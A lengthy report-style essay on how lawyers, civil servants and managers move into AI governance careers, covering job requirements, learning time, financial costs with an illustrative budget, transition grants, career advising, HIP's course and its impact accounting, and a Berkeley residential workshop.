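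Oumou Ly moved from cybersecurity policy to AI policy. In LSE's *Advising on our AI future*, Ly says she advised the Democratic leader in the US Senate on security and technology, took a master's degree in government, and later advised the head of the cybersecurity division at the US government's cybersecurity agency. She then joined a White House team whose work included the national cybersecurity strategy and the 2023 executive order on AI. Ly recommends learning both technology and policy, and says she has spent much of her career explaining each to specialists in the other. But she came to cybersecurity from politics, so her career is weak evidence of what an engineer can expect. Ibrahim Waziri Jr, who has an engineering background and a PhD in information security, is a better example. According to New America's *Ibrahim Waziri Jr*, he is a fellow at the think tank and works on making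 cybersecurity and AI rules easier for engineers to apply.

### Civil servants

For some jobs at public AI bodies, knowledge of government is the main qualification. In its *Strategy Lead* advertisement of March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, sought "a seasoned Whitehall operator" to lead its advice to ministers. Applicants had to have advised ministers or senior officials, know how to get things done across departments, and be able to turn complex material into clear advice quickly. A background in AI policy was desirable but not required. The team had recently worked on reform of the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking, and a Home Office official might already have done similar work. The salary range was £54,415 to £64,995, with new entrants normally starting at the bottom of the range.

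Late-career officials have far fewer leadership posts to aim for. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute advertised for a director to lead its policy, national security and operations work (*Director AISI*). The director runs the organisation of about 200 people jointly with a chief research officer, who is responsible for the science. An official who is not a scientist can therefore help lead a technical institute, provided a scientist of equal rank leads it with them.

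Knowledge of government is valuable partly because outsiders find it hard to acquire. The employers MATS Research interviewed thought that people could not pick up political timing, relationships across party lines and the workings of a bureaucracy from reading alone. But much of this knowledge applies to only one country. A British official who knows which Treasury team can block a proposal would have to learn the equivalent in Brussels or Washington, and may not be eligible for a job there. Even within one organisation, citizenship can matter more for policy staff than for engineers. The UK AI Security Institute sponsors visas and hires almost all nationalities for technical roles, but applicants for non-technical roles must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

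Civil servants who already work near AI policy can move within government. Ben Carroll, another of the 2026 fellows listed by IAPS, held posts in the Ministry of Defence and led work on AI regulation at the British technology department. He now works on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute. Calvin Duff moved further from his old job. After a decade in the Foreign Office, including a posting in Hong Kong and two years of language training, he took a fellowship at GovAI and studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. That work turned his language skills into expertise in one of the subjects on Żurek's list. He then joined the IAPS fellowship, but both fellowships are temporary, so his move is less complete than Carroll's.

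One grantmaker in AI governance, however, told Żurek that advocacy experience is less useful than people think, because the results of policy work are slow and unclear. An advocate may work on a bill for years and never find out which of their actions helped, or whether the bill reduced any risk. For grantmaking, the grantmaker generally preferred to hire someone young with good judgement and the right priorities and let them learn. Żurek points out that the grantmaker had also started early in their career. The argument applies most strongly to claims to know which policies reduce catastrophic risk, and less to knowing how to brief a minister, since an official finds out quickly when a briefing fails.

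### Industry managers

Experience running compliance programmes carries over well to AI companies that must track their own safety commitments. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* to run the operations behind the rules it follows to decide when a model is safe to train and release. It offered $190,000 to $235,000 to someone with at least eight years in compliance or governance programmes where a missed step had serious consequences. The manager tracks which obligations apply to each model, gets risk reports finished on time, collects the security and safety reviews before a launch, and takes policy changes through board approval. Someone who has done this for drug approvals or bank regulation would recognise most of it. Anthropic requires commitment to its safety mission but treats existing knowledge of the policy as "a plus".

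The European Commission's 2027 call includes an equivalent public-sector role, the operations specialist. Operations specialists follow up correspondence with AI developers, track deadlines, prepare briefings and improve the enforcement teams' procedures. The Commission invites project managers to apply, and an understanding of AI policy or technology is an advantage but not a requirement.

People with commercial backgrounds may have to adjust their habits more in a non-profit. One participant in *AI safety is maturing* was used to measuring success by revenue and product performance. They found no comparable measures in an organisation that aims to reduce risk, and said the work of building them was unfinished. The participant with the most direct hiring experience considered non-profit work the best sign of a good operations candidate, ahead of AI safety experience and general professional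 experience. Non-profit managers already know how to plan around grants and meet their conditions, which a manager from a large company may never have had to do.

There are fewer clear examples of managers moving into governance itself. Joping Chai, a speaker at the panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, came from outside the AI safety community after jobs at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. Chai now manages people and operations at Apollo Research, a job in AI safety but not governance. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* mentions a school principal with project management experience who was offered a job at an AI governance think tank as a research manager, keeping researchers' projects on course. Such moves can take several steps. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*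 describes a career that went from ten years running a school in Abu Dhabi to evaluation and consulting in Britain, and then to a full-time AI safety job.

### How long newcomers need to learn the field

Several of these people already had experience in a second field when they moved. O'Buachalla had founded an AI company, and Duff had built neural networks at a NASA research centre before joining the Foreign Office. Employers, universities and law firms also publicise careers that went well. So although the examples show which moves are possible, they are a poor guide to how someone with one occupation and no knowledge of AI will fare.

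Much depends on how quickly a newcomer can learn the context that insiders already have. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing* thought this takes weeks, though a reader doubted it. The participants disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle, while another thought such a person could learn enough in weeks and that seniority mattered more.

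Żurek thinks some jobs require far more than weeks of preparation. Her example is fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for AI safety, connecting them with employers, and advising donors. A fieldbuilder has to decide, for instance, which kinds of specialist the field will need in two years, or which of several similar organisations deserves funding. Żurek thinks this takes a lot of tacit knowledge that people cannot bring from another field or learn in a reading group. She had organised effective altruism groups, which she considered the closest outside experience, and still found the change difficult. Six months of full-time mentored work on the Astra Fellowship, a programme run by Constellation, gave her the contacts and knowledge she needed. She could not imagine entering fieldbuilding from outside without something similar.

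These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different jobs. Within operations, Żurek thinks that large organisations have many posts that need no familiarity with AI safety, while almost every post in a small one needs some.

In 2026 Anthropic advertised two versions of the same job, on the same team, with different requirements. The January advertisement, titled *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, sought a flexible generalist who had, or could quickly develop, a deep understanding of the catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It set no minimum years of experience. The job included helping to propose changes to the policy, looking for better ways to reduce risk, and advising colleagues on regulation. The July version required long compliance experience instead of a deep understanding of the risks, and the job was mainly to keep an established process on schedule.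 Both salary ranges started at $190,000, but the maximum was $285,000 in January and $235,000 in July.

Supervision probably matters too. A new legal officer in Brussels may work with technical and policy specialists who can correct a misunderstanding about how a model works. The only policy director at a five-person organisation has no such colleagues and may repeat the mistake to a legislator. Nobody has followed a group of senior hires to see how long they took to become useful, so "weeks" is best read as an estimate for well-supported people in jobs with clear tasks. For jobs that involve setting strategy, Żurek's six months is a more realistic minimum, though it comes from one person's experience.

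### When to stop studying

Based on more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals, Successif warns that taking courses to make up for a lack of AI knowledge can become "productive procrastination". Many advisees believed they had to become technical experts before they could apply for jobs. Some studied too much because it felt safer than applying, meeting people and showing others their work.

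A course has a syllabus and an end date, and the student usually passes, whereas most job applications fail. Rejection may be especially unpleasant for someone whose colleagues have treated them as an expert for years. It is also hard to know when to stop studying, since AI changes so fast that some of what a person learned last year is already out of date. One participant in *AI safety is maturing* argued that senior outsiders mainly lack connections to the field, which they will not get by studying alone.

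Some study is necessary. A sensible approach is to read several advertisements for the same kind of job, list the requirements one's CV doesn't meet, and study only those. A competition lawyer who does this will probably need to study the AI Act but not machine-learning programming. One person Successif advised aimed for five rejected applications and five unanswered messages a month, so that a rejection counted as progress. Successif has published no comparison of people who studied for longer with people who applied sooner, so its advice rests on its advisers' impressions.

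### Work samples for people who are not researchers

Lawyers, officials and managers often have nothing like a researcher's paper to show an employer, because their best work is confidential or belongs to a former employer. They can instead make something new from public material. Successif suggests opinion articles, blog posts, a newsletter, freelance work and carefully chosen volunteering. These can all make a person better known, but an employer will learn more from a sample that resembles the work in the job.

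In the test for the strategy post at the UK AI Security Institute, candidates receive a short scenario and write a briefing of at most two pages for a minister on a topical AI issue. A good briefing explains the technical facts to a non-expert, sets them in their political and security context, and is easy for a busy decision-maker to use. The test is a good model for practice. An applicant could choose a recent AI incident, set out two or three things the government could do about it, and recommend one. The recommendation matters most, because a summary alone would show only that the applicant had read about the incident.

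Different documents suit other occupations. A lawyer could take a published incident, work out which duties under the AI Act it might breach, and list the documents an investigator should request from the developer. A compliance manager could make a table of an AI company's public safety promises, with each promise's deadline and any evidence that the company has kept it. The program manager at Anthropic maintains a similar tracker. Waziri's project at New America, a more ambitious example from security, is to develop an open-source format that turns executive orders, regulations and frameworks on cybersecurity and AI into machine-readable text, so that engineers and compliance staff can use them more easily.

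AI tools can now produce a respectable draft of almost any of these documents. The UK AI Security Institute responds by encouraging candidates to use AI for the briefing, then requiring them to say at interview which model they used and what they asked it to do, and to explain the judgements they made. Anyone preparing a sample should expect similar questions, such as why they rejected the other options or what new fact would change their recommendation. A sample is therefore more useful if its writer can defend it for half an hour, even if that means keeping it short.

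Employers told MATS Research that experience in a real policy process, such as at a legislator's office or think tank, was far more valuable than a policy project done alone. A real client has deadlines, objections and reasons to ignore good advice, and can later act as a referee. One person advised by Successif found such clients by offering four organisations specific help with managing people and measuring results, though none had advertised for a volunteer. The commitments ranged from a two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months. The work eventually led to an invitation to join an AI safety organisation's advisory board.

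## What the move costs, and grants that pay for it

Volunteering, courses and work samples take time, which people with jobs usually have to find in their evenings and weekends. An urban planning consultant in his late fifties, who kept an unusually careful count of his hours, reported in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) that he had spent about 740 on a move into work on extreme risks by the end of 2024. That is more than 18 weeks of full-time work, or 17 months at ten hours a week, and it included three courses, four conferences and about 140 conversations. In the first four months of 2025 he applied for 27 more jobs and spent 27 hours on work tests, for which employers paid him $1,510. After 50 rejections, he became operations director at MATS in June 2025.

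He thought his core skills had barely grown in that time, but he had come to understand the field and made contacts in it, including three of the referees he named. So he had spent most of the 740 hours making thirty years of experience recognisable to employers in the field. He could do this because he had savings, a supportive family, part-time work and no deadline.

Others can less easily afford the move. Marais, a freelance web designer, describes treating paid work as a side project for six months while redesigning websites for two AI safety groups without pay. One reader of that account had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for operations work in high-impact organisations. Another reader's career mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. These are individual stories from people who chose to comment,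 but they fit the interview study's finding that some people cannot afford to try.

### Pay, pensions and family life

Whether the move raises or lowers someone's pay depends on their current salary. The UK AI Security Institute's strategy post paid at most £64,995, and a senior lawyer or bank compliance manager in London may well earn twice that. But a civil servant on £60,000 would get a rise from GovAI's research fellowship, which starts at £84,000.

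Pensions and seniority are easier to overlook. A civil servant who resigns stops building up a public-sector pension, which a think tank with a dozen staff is unlikely to match. Someone who lives on a grant has no employer to pay into a pension or cover sick leave. People who have spent twenty years in one institution also give up their standing there, and may not be able to return at the same grade if the move fails.

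Some people limit these losses by searching slowly and refusing temporary work. 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* reports that Cameron, a former product manager in finance, decided to move in August 2023 and started a job at MATS in January 2025. Cameron, whose second daughter was born around that time, would not leave London and wanted a stable, permanent job, which ruled out fellowships and grant-funded work. Cameron made about 20 applications in those 17 months. Renn, who had spent more than ten years in humanitarian communications, found a job at SaferAI in five or six months and did contract work at another AI organisation during the search. 80,000 Hours chose people who had succeeded, so their searches may have been shorter than most.

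The expense of the move may determine who enters the field. A reader of Marais asked whether employers were selecting people who could withstand long uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. Marais wondered whether some of this selection was appropriate, since the field depends on a small number of donors and its jobs are uncertain too. A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* also defended obstacles as a filter for commitment, but conceded that family duties would stop some people however committed they were. This considerably weakens the argument, because a parent who cannot go six months without pay may care just as much about the work as a single person with savings.

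### Location and eligibility

Many AI governance jobs are in Washington, Brussels, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. A grant or an employer can pay for removal vans and a deposit on a flat, but the larger difficulties often fall on the rest of the family. A partner may have to leave a good job, children may have to change schools, and nobody may be left nearby to look after an elderly parent.

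Living elsewhere also makes it harder to meet employers. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington. The planning consultant stayed in the Bay Area for a week after a conference and worked in the two buildings where MATS operates, which gave him confidence when he later applied there. Some training also requires being in a particular city. The Deep Field Fellowship, listed in BlueDot's *Programs*, runs full-time in San Francisco for eight weeks from February 2027. BlueDot covers flights, housing and food, but a parent would still need eight weeks of childcare.

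Money cannot remove legal barriers such as the citizenship rules for government posts in Brussels and Washington. People generally need an employer to sponsor them for a security clearance, and a clearance from one country does not give access to another country's secrets.

Experienced people have had longer than graduates to acquire shares, clients and business ties, so conflict-of-interest rules affect them more. US law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. An engineer with shares in an AI developer might have to sell them before joining a team that regulates the company, and a spouse's job there could be harder to deal with. Lawyers must still keep former clients' information confidential. British civil servants leaving government may need permission to take an outside job, and the government can attach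 conditions such as a temporary ban on lobbying. Anyone considering a government post should check these rules before putting hundreds of hours into preparation.

### A hypothetical budget

Suppose a compliance manager with two children earns $150,000 a year plus $12,000 in employer pension contributions, a total of $13,500 a month. The AI governance jobs the manager could get pay $110,000 plus $5,500 in pension contributions. The manager resigns, makes ten serious applications and has heard back about all of them after ten months. If none leads to an offer, finding a job in the old occupation at the old salary takes three more months. These figures are invented, and pay is before tax.

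A successful search costs the manager $135,000 in lost pay and pension contributions, and a failed one costs $175,500. If the search succeeds, the manager also takes a cut of $46,500 a year, or $139,500 over the first three years.

The family needs less cash than this to get through the search. If it spends $8,000 a month and the manager's partner takes home $3,000, savings fall by $5,000 a month, or $50,000 over ten months. Courses and conference travel might add $5,000. A family with $55,000 in savings could just afford a successful search, but would run out of money during the three extra months after a failed one.

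The chance of getting at least one offer depends on how similarly employers judge applicants. If each of ten applications has a 10% chance of success and employers judge independently, the chance of at least one offer is 65% (1 minus 0.9 to the power of ten). But employers may share criteria, such as the familiarity with the field that gergo calls context, and that would lower the chance.

Suppose one in five managers like this one has a background these employers recognise and a 40% chance with each application, while the other four each have a 2.5% chance. The average chance per application is still 10%, but the chance that a manager picked at random gets at least one offer falls to 38%, because the recognised managers get several offers each while most of the others get none.

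| | Employers judge independently | Employers share criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one offer from ten applications | 65% | 38% |
| Average pay and pension lost in searching, per successful move | $229,000 | $424,000 |
| Chance that the next application succeeds after five rejections | 10% | 3% |

The second row divides the average loss, including the losses of people who fail, by the chance of success. The third row is more useful to an applicant. If employers judge independently, five rejections are bad luck and the sixth application is as promising as the first. If they share criteria, five rejections make it about 98% likely that the manager is in the group they don't recognise, so sending the same application again is nearly pointless. The manager would do better to ask an insider to read it, find a referee the employers know, or try a regulator instead of a think tank.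 One change might also improve the manager's chances with many employers at once.

Nobody has measured how closely employers' hiring decisions match. Their criteria are not identical. For example, a bank's compliance department probably looks for different things from an AI safety organisation.

The budget also shows that resigning first is expensive. If the manager makes the same ten applications while still employed, the chance of an offer is the same and a failed search costs no pay. Resigning makes financial sense only if working full-time on the move greatly improves that chance or brings an offer much sooner. A reader of *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* suggested staying in a well-paid career and donating instead. The planning consultant agreed that this might do more good sooner, but he was tired of his old job and wanted to do the work himself.

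### How transition grants work

A transition grant pays a person to work full-time on changing careers. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* programme offers $20,000 to $200,000 for moves into AI safety or biosecurity. By November 2026 BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million across 84 of these grants, an average of about $63,000 each. BlueDot does not give separate figures for governance.

The application takes about 45 minutes. Applicants describe their recent work, link to samples of it, and set out milestones, a budget and how their plan could help reduce catastrophic risks. BlueDot first checks whether another of its grants would suit them better. It then reviews the evidence for promising applicants, sometimes with help from an outside expert or a referee, and interviews some of them. A decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot and the successful applicant then agree on the amount, the duration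 and any milestones.

During the grant, recipients send brief weekly updates and have regular meetings to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. They can get introductions to people in the field. At the end, they report on what they produced and what they will do next. A recipient who finds a full-time job early returns the unspent money. The grant is not a salary, and BlueDot advises recipients to check how their country taxes it.

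In the hypothetical budget, a grant of $63,000 would cover the family's $55,000 shortfall over ten months if tax took no more than $8,000. It would replace less than half of the lost pay and would not make up for the lower salary afterwards. It could improve the manager's chances of a job offer if the manager used the time to produce good work or meet employers. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that a grant also reassures successful people that someone in this unfamiliar field will back them. The post adds that a grant helps only those who already want to move, and that something else has to interest them first.

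Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers more kinds of activity, including graduate study, unpaid internships, professional certificates and periods of exploration. For example, it would consider paying an experienced management consultant to spend three months exploring and applying for jobs, or a professor to take a year's sabbatical to look into AI governance. Sabbaticals particularly suit established people, because they can return to their jobs afterwards. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement, each up to 250 words, along with a short budget, a CV and any university transcripts. Coefficient Giving aims to reply within six weeks and sometimes interviews applicants briefly.

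The two funders also give different weight to an applicant's other sources of money. BlueDot asks what its grant would change, but will fund someone who could have made the move without it. Coefficient Giving looks for people who cannot otherwise find enough funding, or whose funding comes with serious restrictions. It may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere, and may reduce or shorten a grant if the recipient gets other income.

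Resigning in the expectation of a second grant from Coefficient Giving is risky. Putz, who worked on the team that ran the programme when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, described the grants as one-off by default and mostly for less than a year, with PhDs the main exception.

Open Philanthropy reported awarding $6,725,013 for career development and transitions from 2022 to 2024, about $2.2 million a year. It did not give the number of grants, so its average grant cannot be compared with BlueDot's. Much of the money probably went to students. The programme began in 2020 as support for graduate study, and when Open Philanthropy later opened it explicitly to later-career people, it expected graduate study to remain a large share of grants.

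### Whom the conditions exclude

BlueDot does not let recipients keep even a part-time job. That rules out a civil servant who could drop to three days a week but could not resign, and anyone whose family depends on their employer's health insurance. Coefficient Giving is more flexible, and once funded four months of part-time study and internships for Robi Rahman, who was finishing a master's degree.

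BlueDot also wants evidence that applicants are already moving into the field. This is reasonable, since anyone can say they intend to change career, but people with young children or long working hours have the least time to produce such evidence. BlueDot softens the rule by accepting professional achievements and comparable work from other fields. People can also apply for a Rapid Grant of up to $20,000, which can pay for their time and living costs while they try something out. According to BlueDot's *Grants*, it has awarded 1,359 of these, worth $4.3 million in total, or about $3,200 each on average. That might pay for a conference trip or a few weeks of unpaid leave.

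BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia, and it generally doesn't fund master's degrees or PhDs. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country and funds degrees, but it particularly wants people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risks or the long-term future. An experienced official who has only just become interested may fail with this funder for the same reason as with employers. The two funders may also tend to reach the same decisions, because Coefficient Giving announced in May 2026 that it would assess applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, while keeping the final decision for itself.

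Both funders support work on catastrophic risks, which is only part of AI governance. A privacy lawyer who wants to stop recruitment software from discriminating against disabled applicants would struggle to meet BlueDot's criteria, however strong the plan.

The rules have also changed quickly. In March 2026 BlueDot was still designing a scheme for people with strong track records, which it described in *The Bridge*. In April it reserved its transition grants mainly for its own course participants, alumni, facilitators and active community members. By November it had opened them to people who had never taken one of its courses, so someone who ruled out applying in the spring may now be eligible. Such changes may partly explain why a successful career changer in *New talent is coming to AI safety* called transition grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

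### What recipients did next

Neither BlueDot nor Coefficient Giving has published an overall account of what its grant recipients did next. Putz, who worked at Open Philanthropy, made an informed guess that most people on its programme found paid positions in less than a year, but this covers people of all ages and several fields.

Coefficient Giving describes four successful grant recipients. Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law into AI governance with a 2020 grant that paid for a year of reading, seminars and research at two institutes. A second grant supported a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge. Rahman went from chemical engineering to data science, and now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other two went into technical work. One of them, Bryce Cai, estimated that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant, which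 suggests that the grant sped up the move but wasn't necessary for it. Coefficient Giving chose these four examples itself, and does not describe any of them as having had a long career before the grant.

An outside evaluation of a similar funder gives a more balanced picture. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public information on 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. Eleven went as well as expected or better, six fell short or failed, and there was very little information on the other six, though some of those grantees may have produced work they never put online. Some grants were not for career changes, including one for educational videos about AI and another for a community centre in Moscow.

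Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. This supports BlueDot's demand for evidence, although that demand also favours applicants who could afford to do the work unpaid first.

Better information about results may follow. The funder Coefficient Giving noted in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) that organisations applying for money to help people change career tracked their results in very different ways, and said clearer standards might help. BlueDot already collects final reports from its recipients and may contact them again later. It could use their replies to publish how many of the 84 had a paid job in the field a year after their grant ended, and how many of those jobs were in governance.

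## Career advice, courses and short workshops

People who cannot resign or live on a grant can get help with the move in the evenings, at weekends or during a few days of leave. Successif gives individual advice, High Impact Professionals runs a six-week online course, and two organisations held short residential events in Berkeley, California, in the late summer of 2026. These options cost participants far less than six months without pay. But none of them comes with a job or changes how employers screen applications, so they can help only by improving applicants' knowledge, contacts and job search.

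### Individual advice

When Successif launched its AI programme in 2023, its staff were already researching the job market. They read organisations' strategy documents, interviewed people in the field and built a database of jobs that seemed especially useful for preventing catastrophes. Each entry lists the job's tasks, the skills required, the organisations where it could matter most and the questions interviewers often ask. Successif published only part of the database, because it did not want to help people with other motives win the same jobs. Its clients can therefore get information that is hard to find elsewhere.

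An adviser helps the client assess their skills, choose which jobs to aim for and decide what to do next. They then set tasks, check on progress, comment on applications and hold practice interviews. Successif has described the usual arrangement as several calls and emails over several months, and at the time it was accepting a large share of applicants. It also looks for candidates for organisations with hard-to-fill posts, so a few clients may hear of a job before it is advertised.

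Successif's 2023 programme included self-guided training in policy advocacy, policy analysis, governance research and dealing with the media. It did not cover the facts of AI policy, because BlueDot and GovAI already taught them. The policy analysis module taught people to diagnose a policy problem, find a workable solution and defend it. It could suit a lawyer who has never written a policy proposal, but a former adviser to ministers would learn little from it.

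Much of the advice is about persistence. According to Successif's *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation*, many clients send a few applications, have a couple of introductory calls and lose heart when nothing comes of them. People with unusual expertise may need to search for longer because fewer jobs suit them. Clients also doubt themselves. Successif encourages them to ask what evidence they have for beliefs such as "I am too old for a transition", and often they have none. However, some people in the field report prejudice against older applicants, which applicants will still face even if they become more confident.

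The other main lesson is to meet people. One client talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable job, and one of those conversations eventually led to a referral. Others needed only a few conversations. Successif thinks networking is far more effective than applying for twenty jobs that each attract hundreds of applicants. This is plausible because many jobs in AI safety go to people the employer already knows or has heard about. But networking is slow too. If each conversation takes an hour to arrange and hold, 100 of them take as long as 25 four-hour applications. Successif has not published a comparison of the two approaches.

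Networking also helps one applicant partly at the expense of others. If every serious candidate for a post had a recommendation from an insider, the recommendations would no longer set any of them apart. The field gains only when networking leads an employer to a better candidate than it would otherwise have found, or to create a job for someone it did not know it needed. Both happen, but a career adviser has little control over either.

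Successif says it does not guarantee a job, apply on a client's behalf or offer therapy. It gives four examples of clients who received job offers. Only the school principal's offer came from an AI governance organisation. The others were an engineer who moved into communications, a digital designer who became a project director and a consultant who became a research manager, all at organisations working on technical safety. Successif has not published how many of its more than 200 clients found work in the field, so these examples show that the route is possible but not whether advice usually leads to a job.

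### A six-week course

High Impact Professionals (HIP) puts people in small groups instead of giving each one an adviser. Its Impact Accelerator Program is a free, six-week online course for mid-career and senior people who are broadly sympathetic to effective altruism and don't yet work at an organisation that HIP considers high-impact. According to HIP's *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program*, participants spend two to three hours a week reading and working on a career plan, plus an hour and a half in a group session. The total is 21 to 27 hours, which most people can fit around a job. Participants can also have individual calls with each other and join extra sessions after the course ends.

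From the second week, the groups hold what HIP calls mastermind sessions, in which one participant describes the biggest obstacle to their move and the others suggest ways around it. For example, a civil servant might say that every think tank has rejected them at the first stage, and a former recruiter in the group might notice that their CV lists grades and departments but no results. The group also gives people a reason to do what they said they would do the week before.

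The method depends on having good people in the group. High Impact Professionals' *Learnings from running programs for busy people* reports that the most common comment after the first week is about the high calibre of the other participants. The organisation worries that admitting weaker people would drive away the strongest, so it selects carefully. Selection is now the main limit on its growth. In autumn 2026 it was advertising for someone to choose participants, as part of a plan to expand from five staff to about 14 and support hundreds of career changes a year.

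The course suits people less well if they already know they want to work in AI governance. HIP asks participants to consider how they could do the most good with their careers, so they spend part of the six weeks comparing options that may have nothing to do with AI. The other members of the group can help improve a participant's plan and morale, but they may be managers and doctors who know nobody at a think tank or a regulator and so can't vouch for the participant to an employer in the field.

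High Impact Professionals (HIP) tries to fill this gap with its Talent Directory, a database that recruiters can search. Employers can nominate "Top Candidates", such as people who reached the last stage of a hiring round but did not get the job. Other employers can treat a nomination as evidence of quality, which is particularly useful when an applicant's earlier career is hard to assess. In 2025 the directory had more than 4,000 profiles, including over 200 Top Candidates nominated by about 40 organisations, and HIP knew of 22 hires. The real number is probably higher, because HIP often learns of hires late or not at all, but a profile alone is clearly a weak way to look for a job.

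The organisations Kairos and Constellation support a similar idea for AI safety. Their *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes Talent Commons, a directory in which organisations share information about applicants and programme participants who have agreed to this sharing. MATS was among the first to help test it. If employers use it, an outsider who does well in one selection process will not have to start again in the next. But an unfavourable first impression could spread in the same way, which would make rejections even more closely linked.

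### How High Impact Professionals counts its results

High Impact Professionals (HIP) estimates that in 2025 it supported more than 50 career transitions, mainly through the course, and about 70 new pledges to give to charity. It values the result at $2.5 million of "counterfactual impact", meaning impact that would not have happened without its work, and reports an impact multiplier of 16.2. If the multiplier is impact divided by spending, HIP spent about $154,000. That is plausible for an organisation with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, but it probably leaves out the unpaid time of the volunteers who lead almost all the groups.

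For each career change, HIP estimates, in dollars, how much good the person will do in a year in the new job. It then makes two reductions, which it calls the individual counterfactual and the programme counterfactual. The first presumably allows for what would have happened without this person in the job, and the second for the chance that the person would have moved without HIP. HIP adds up the remaining value over two and a half years, or over the length of the contract if that is shorter.

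Pledges make up about a tenth of HIP's claimed impact, which leaves roughly $2.25 million for about 50 career changes, or about $45,000 each. To reach that figure, HIP might value a job at $90,000 a year, halve this because another candidate would have done half as much good, credit itself with 40% of the rest, and count two and a half years of work. These inputs are invented to illustrate the calculation.

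The limit of two and a half years is cautious, since many people will stay in the field longer. The estimates in the formula are much less certain. If HIP took twice the credit it deserved for each career change, the true multiplier would be about 9 instead of 16. The value of a year's work is especially hard to estimate in governance. A malaria charity can count the children it treats, whereas a policy adviser may spend the year on a bill that fails, or on one that would have passed anyway.

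The count of transitions is more reliable than the dollar figure. HIP questions participants during the course, follows up after one, two and six months, and then sends reminders every six months. In its 2025 review, it removed from the count a few earlier transitions that had not worked out.

The proportion of participants who change career has nevertheless fallen. High Impact Professionals' *Fall 2024 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2024) gave it as 33%. The organisation's later calls for applications gave running totals after four, seven and, most recently, nine rounds of the course.

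| Rounds completed | Participants in total | Moved into "high-impact careers" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 143 | 38 | 27% |
| Seven | 359 | 79 | 22% |
| Nine | 569 | 97 | 17% |

Between the last two counts, HIP gained 210 participants but only 18 transitions. Much of the fall in the share who moved is probably due to timing, because HIP says most successes happen in the months after the course, and recent participants have had little time to find a job. Results for earlier groups did improve with time. HIP first reported 38 transitions for all four rounds to the end of 2024, but later counted 43 among the 130 or so people who took part that year. But the course has also grown quickly, and the job market may have become harder. HIP could separate these explanations by publishing the share of each round's participants who had moved a year after finishing.

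HIP has not published how many of the 2025 transitions were into AI governance, or even into AI safety as a whole. Its "high-impact careers" also include jobs at GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Malaria Consortium, and new companies whose founders plan to give away the profits. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* lists global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks among the problems its participants work on.

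High Impact Professionals' (HIP) clearest governance example is a participant who became a contractor for the Office of AI Policy in the US state of Utah, working on forecasts of AI risk and possible future scenarios, which the office had not previously planned to explore. The participant credited HIP with clarifying their goals and restarting their job search. But they had worked in AI safety before and were returning after three years devoted to meditation. Helping someone return to a field they know is much easier than helping a newcomer enter it. The participant has since co-founded Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems.

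### Residential events

A short residential event lets participants spend several days with people who already work in the field, which an online course mostly cannot do. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton ran Lateral Workshop in Berkeley from 11 to 13 September 2026, as their project in a three-month programme for people who do non-research work in AI safety. They invited mid-career and senior people with experience in areas such as government, national security, law and coalition building. Participants had one-to-one meetings, small discussions and talks by people from the field, and met more people who work in it at an evening party. The organisers paid for travel, food and accommodation, and planned to follow up with online sessions and check-ins.

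In announcing the event, Lateral Workshop said the professionals its organisers had talked to rarely lacked useful skills. They had trouble working out the field's priorities, knew few people in it and had little free time to study. They also found it hard to judge whether the field was serious, because it is young and lacks many of the usual signs of an established profession. Moving into it was also a financial risk, which the organisers attributed partly to employers' tendency to reject the same people.

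A weekend workshop can help with some of these obstacles. Someone who has heard a policy adviser describe an ordinary working day will find job advertisements easier to understand, and might also meet two or three people who will answer an email. The workshop also covered salaries and grants, so that participants could work out what a move would cost them. It could not give them more free time or make employers more willing to risk hiring an outsider, though an employer who has spent a weekend with a candidate may feel safer doing so.

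Lateral's organisers also argue that a step is missing between introductory courses and the programmes that lead to jobs. A future researcher can follow a BlueDot course with a technical boot camp and then a mentored research programme, but for an operations manager the next step after the same course is, in the organisers' words, to "get hired, somehow". Their argument fits operations better than governance, where fellowships provide an intermediate step, though many experienced people cannot leave a job or a family to take one.

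Lateral received over 700 applications and enlarged the event, but still rejected most of them. Lateral Workshop reports that by far the most common reason was that applicants had not absorbed the field's priorities. The organisers decided to interview nearly everyone who could explain these priorities clearly. They advised the rest to read about the field, to consider risks that governments and companies neglect, and to explain step by step how the harm they feared could happen. They also noticed that some applicants seemed to be guessing which answer the organisers wanted, and that applications written by AI did consistently worse.

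The organisers had made a working knowledge of AI safety an entry requirement, which makes this finding less surprising. Still, it shows that hundreds of experienced professionals were interested enough to apply but could not yet describe the field in terms its members recognised. Some of them probably understood the field's priorities and disagreed with them. For example, the organisers regard discrimination by recruitment software as a valid concern that belongs in a neighbouring field. A lawyer who worries most about such discrimination will not gain much from more reading, and a job with a regulator or in corporate AI governance may be a better goal.

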